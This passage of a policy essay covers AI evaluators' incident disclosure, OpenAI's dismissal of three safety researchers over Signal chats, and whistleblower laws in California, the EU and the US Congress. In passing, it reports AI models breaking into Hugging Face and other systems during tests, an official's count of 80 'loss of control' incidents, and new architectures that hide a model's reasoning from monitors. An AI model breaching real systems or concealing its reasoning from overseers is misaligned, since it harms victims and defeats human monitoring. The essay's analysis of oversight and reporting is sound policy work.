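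The main objection is confidentiality. Anthropic's incidents were a private matter, and an evaluator that tells one developer about another's failures will soon lose the trust of both. But Irregular could have sent a first warning without mentioning Anthropic. It could have told each client that some of its own test machines had been connected to the internet by mistake, and asked the client to pause its tests, keep its logs and look for contact with real systems. This would have revealed nothing that a client had told Irregular in confidence, because the fault was in Irregular's own environment. Irregular could then have given the details of each breach only to the developer whose model was involved.

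An early general warning is worth sending even if it alarms some clients needlessly. On 27 July Irregular may not have known which of its clients were affected, so a warning to all of them might have led some to interrupt important tests for nothing. But a developer loses little by pausing a hacking test for a day or two, and if it doesn't pause, it may have to explain why to a victim. A general warning can also bring publicity, as Martin's article shows, because the more people know about an incident, the sooner a journalist is likely to ask about it. An evaluator that worries about this can ask its clients to keep the warning private while they investigate.

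Sharing transcripts is harder, since they may contain a developer's secrets and a victim's data. Irregular suggests that evaluators and developers agree on a framework for sharing them before anything goes wrong. OpenAI said in August that it would establish clearer processes for notifying others of incidents and escalating them. A contract could also require the evaluator to tell every client within 24 hours about a fault in an environment they share, even if it hasn't finished investigating. A developer that signed it couldn't later complain that the evaluator had broken confidentiality by warning a rival.

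## Employees who warn: the 2026 OpenAI dismissals and whistleblower law

A developer's own staff may already know something that an evaluator misses after weeks of studying a model. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October 2026 that cited The New York Times.

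In their letter, the lawmakers wrote mainly about three other people, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed four weeks earlier, and called them "apparent whistleblowers". A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command to someone who can act on it. It is doubtful that the three had done this, because they say talking to outsiders was part of their jobs.

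### The three dismissals

Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. The paper argued that companies should preserve this reasoning because people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

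Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted it in an internal OpenAI channel. In August he helped write a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

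On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected Greenblatt, who denies being the source, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats with him, some of which had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

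### What the two sides say

According to Korbak, OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, but it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. In posts quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he said he believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

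OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had lost her job for opening an executive's email. By her account, reported in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

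OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

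Neither side disputes the dismissals, the phone checks or the use of Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers mishandled secrets and why they lost their jobs. OpenAI has not published its evidence. Its explanation of Wang's dismissal is particularly hard to follow, because a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

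Some evidence also favours OpenAI. According to thezvi, Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI then chose him to work with METR, which would be surprising if it wanted to silence him. Nobody can now read the disappearing messages, which might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's suspicions.

A third possibility is that OpenAI sincerely suspected the wrong people. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation". The public evidence can't settle the question. OpenAI could have narrowed it by giving the researchers specific reasons in writing, as Balesni publicly invited it to do. Protecting an employee's privacy, the usual reason for a company's silence about a dismissal,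 is a weak reason to withhold the details from that employee.

The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. When OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators that month, Balesni said that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access (quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

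### Why evaluators need employees who talk

Employees know things that don't appear in a model's answers, such as which monitor keeps failing or which test the team skipped to meet a deadline. An evaluator that doesn't know the team skipped a test may never ask about it.

Suppose that five engineers know about a fault, and that each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to a visiting evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is:

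1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If fear of dismissal lowers each engineer's chance of speaking up to 5%, the evaluator has about a 23% chance of hearing about the fault. This figure assumes that the engineers decide independently, but news of a dismissal reaches all of them at once, and they may all stay silent.

The dismissals can deter other employees from speaking to outsiders whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but it is easy to believe, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The safest course is to say nothing to evaluators.

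In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help innocent employees, whatever these three did. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, including model architectures (the models' internal designs). Apollo, by contrast, must involve OpenAI before talking in depth to anyone outside an approved list. It can ask to speak to other employees, Boise State Public Radio reports, but the most useful informant may be an engineer it has never heard of.

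### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is a duty

The standard account of the ethics comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who developed it in the early 1980s while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. He gave five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
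3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried every other internal route, including the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

If the first three conditions hold, De George thinks the employee may go public. If all five hold, the employee must.

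The two employees who warned about OpenAI's monitoring met the second condition. If they also went to the board without result, and were right to expect serious harm, De George would have permitted them to tell the public. They would have had a duty to do so only if they also had evidence, such as logs showing unmonitored tests, and a reason to expect that publicity would change the company's practice.

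De George's conditions fit slow dangers such as a badly placed fuel tank better than urgent ones. An employee who learns on Tuesday about a danger in Thursday's release can't work through every level of management in time. The fourth condition is also too strict for a confidential warning, because De George was writing about going public, which can badly damage an innocent company. A regulator or evaluator that can keep a secret may check a suspicion at much less risk to the company, so weaker evidence should be enough.

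Michael Davis, another philosopher, made a deeper criticism in his 1996 essay "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing". De George treats the whistleblower much like a passer-by who can prevent an injury. But passers-by have a duty to help mainly when helping is easy, and whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many also speak too late to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, told investigators about the O-rings after the crew had died, yet it seems wrong to say he had no duty to testify.

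Davis thought the duty comes from complicity. On his theory, employees must reveal what they have learned through their work if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, they correctly believe on good grounds that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. This explains why an engineer who built a faulty monitor has a stronger duty than someone in payroll who read a memo about it.

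Davis's theory has trouble with reasonable mistakes, though. A developer that has tested carefully and wrongly believes its model is safe may be about to hurt people without doing anything morally wrong. Under Davis's conditions, its employees then have no duty to speak, which can't be right if they know about the danger. De George's first condition handles this case better because it concerns harm. Davis's theory becomes more useful once leaders have heard a well-supported warning and dismissed it without good reason. Their mistake is then no longer reasonable, and an employee who keeps working on the release is helping them do wrong.

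Telling a manager about a grave danger is nearly always a duty, because it usually takes little effort and gives away no secrets. Going outside the company becomes a duty when the internal warning has failed or would arrive too late, the evidence is good, an outside recipient could prevent the harm, and the employee wouldn't have to sacrifice too much. How much she would have to sacrifice depends heavily on the law. An engineer with a mortgage and no legal protection may be excused for staying silent, but she would have much less of an excuse if the law guaranteed her job and let her report anonymously.

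### The 2024 letter and what followed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They wanted protection for warnings inside the company and, if those failed, for warnings to the public.

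The next month, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). The 2024 letter mostly asked companies for promises. By late 2026 California had passed a law to protect some AI employees, the European Union had extended its whistleblower rules to AI, and Congress was considering a bill.

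### California's SB 53

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's safety provisions, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Developers can't forbid these reports by contract, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

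California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw only the Hugging Face break-in might not have met that threshold. The law also protects a narrow group of people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A software engineer who discovers a dangerous fault while working on billing could fall outside the law.

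SB 53 probably covered Korbak, whose work included investigating a major incident. If he warned his managers about a danger that he reasonably thought could become catastrophic, the law could protect those warnings. He would have to show that they probably contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding standard, and vague references to trust would not meet it. But the law would not protect what Korbak said to METR, which isn't a government authority or part of OpenAI.

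### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects anyone who learns about a breach through work, including employees, former employees, the self-employed, volunteers, and workers for contractors and suppliers, if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true. They can report through their organisation's internal channel or go directly to the competent authority. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an online tool that accepts anonymous reports.

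The directive also protects whistleblowers who go public if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months (six in complicated cases), or if there are reasonable grounds to think the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason.

The directive's main limitation for AI is that it covers only reports about breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a careless developer will often be in breach, but a careful one that reached the wrong conclusion may not be. An employee who reasonably suspects a breach is protected even if there wasn't one, but an employee who knows that the company followed the rules and still misjudged the risk has a weaker claim. The directive is also hard to use outside Europe. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco can't expect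 a Californian court to apply it.

### The American bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from contacting the government.

The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak. This standard would suit reasonable mistakes much better than a test based on illegality. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and one who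 suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November (The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)). Two weeks later, Congress still had not agreed on the defence bill, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

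### Three people who might speak

Applying these laws to three people who learn that a model is dangerous makes it easier to see how the laws differ. The first is an employee of the developer who tells an embedded evaluator. The second works for the evaluator and reports the danger to the authorities. The third, a contractor the developer hired to test its safeguards, also goes to the authorities.

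| | Employee who tells an evaluator | Evaluator's employee who tells the authorities | Contractor who tells the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU directive | Only if the developer has made the evaluator its reporting channel | Yes, for a breach of EU law | Yes, for a breach of EU law |
| Proposed US act | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |

An employee who warns an evaluator has the least protection, because all three laws protect reports to particular recipients, and an evaluator usually isn't one of them. This gap is serious because the evaluator may be the only outsider in the building who can understand the warning, and the developer invited it in to look for this kind of problem. The EU directive offers a partial solution, since it lets an organisation appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, and a developer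 could appoint its evaluator. Elsewhere, a developer could promise in writing not to punish employees for what they tell an embedded evaluator about safety. That would be weaker than a law, but much better than leaving employees to guess whether they'd be punished.

A developer can't dismiss an evaluator's employee, because it isn't her employer, but it can retaliate by ending the evaluator's contract or asking for someone else to do the work. SB 53 mainly covers how a developer treats its own staff. The proposed American act covers employees and contractors of AI companies, and an evaluation nonprofit may not count as an AI company. The EU directive would help her most because it also protects organisations connected to the whistleblower through work. If she reported a breach to the AI Office, the developer could not lawfully punish her employer by cancelling its contract.

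Sources differ on how the American proposals treat contractors. The Legal 500 says that Grassley's original bill covers them, while Sayidali and colleagues say the defence amendment added them. Either version would improve on SB 53. OpenAI already requires its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and a letter on Senator Schatz's website asked whether the company followed the same rules. But a supplier's channel may not help a contractor much if it leads to a manager there who has never seen the model and doesn't want to upset OpenAI.

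### When the leaders are the ones who are mistaken

Companies have good reasons to limit what their employees disclose. As with evaluators, the main worry is trade secrets, and the worry has some basis. Shortly before the dismissals, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings, according to Free Press Journal. Staff may also speak less openly to one another if they think a colleague will pass on every tentative concern. And an employee often sees only part of the evidence. Someone who discovers that a monitor was off, for example, may not know that another team was running a second one.

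These are good reasons to send most warnings to the company first. But an internal channel works well only when leaders lack a fact, and works badly when they know it and have misjudged its importance. The two employees who complained about monitoring did reach executives, who apparently understood them but decided that speed mattered more. Another complaint through the same channel would have gone to the same executives.

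It is hard to know how much difference better monitoring would have made. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI designed those monitors after learning what had happened, so they may perform better in a replay than they would have in July. Still, the result suggests that the employees were asking for something worthwhile. The House Democrats say that OpenAI didn't mention the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August, and that they learned about the warnings from a newspaper.

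A board that doesn't depend on the executives can overcome some of this, but Balesni's experience shows its limits. He discussed his proposal with a board member, but board members may share the executives' view or rely on them to explain the evidence. An outside authority is less likely to have the same blind spot, and it can protect most of what the company wants to keep secret. An attorney general, for example, can read a confidential memo without publishing it.

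This is harder in the researchers' case because they feared that new architectures would hide a model's reasoning, and developers guard their architectures more closely than any other information. But an employee can usually describe an architecture's effect without revealing its design. An evaluator who heard "The new model writes down a third as much of its reasoning, and our monitor now misses twice as many bad actions" would know what to test, and the statement would give a rival very little help. A developer could tell its staff in advance that they may always say this much.
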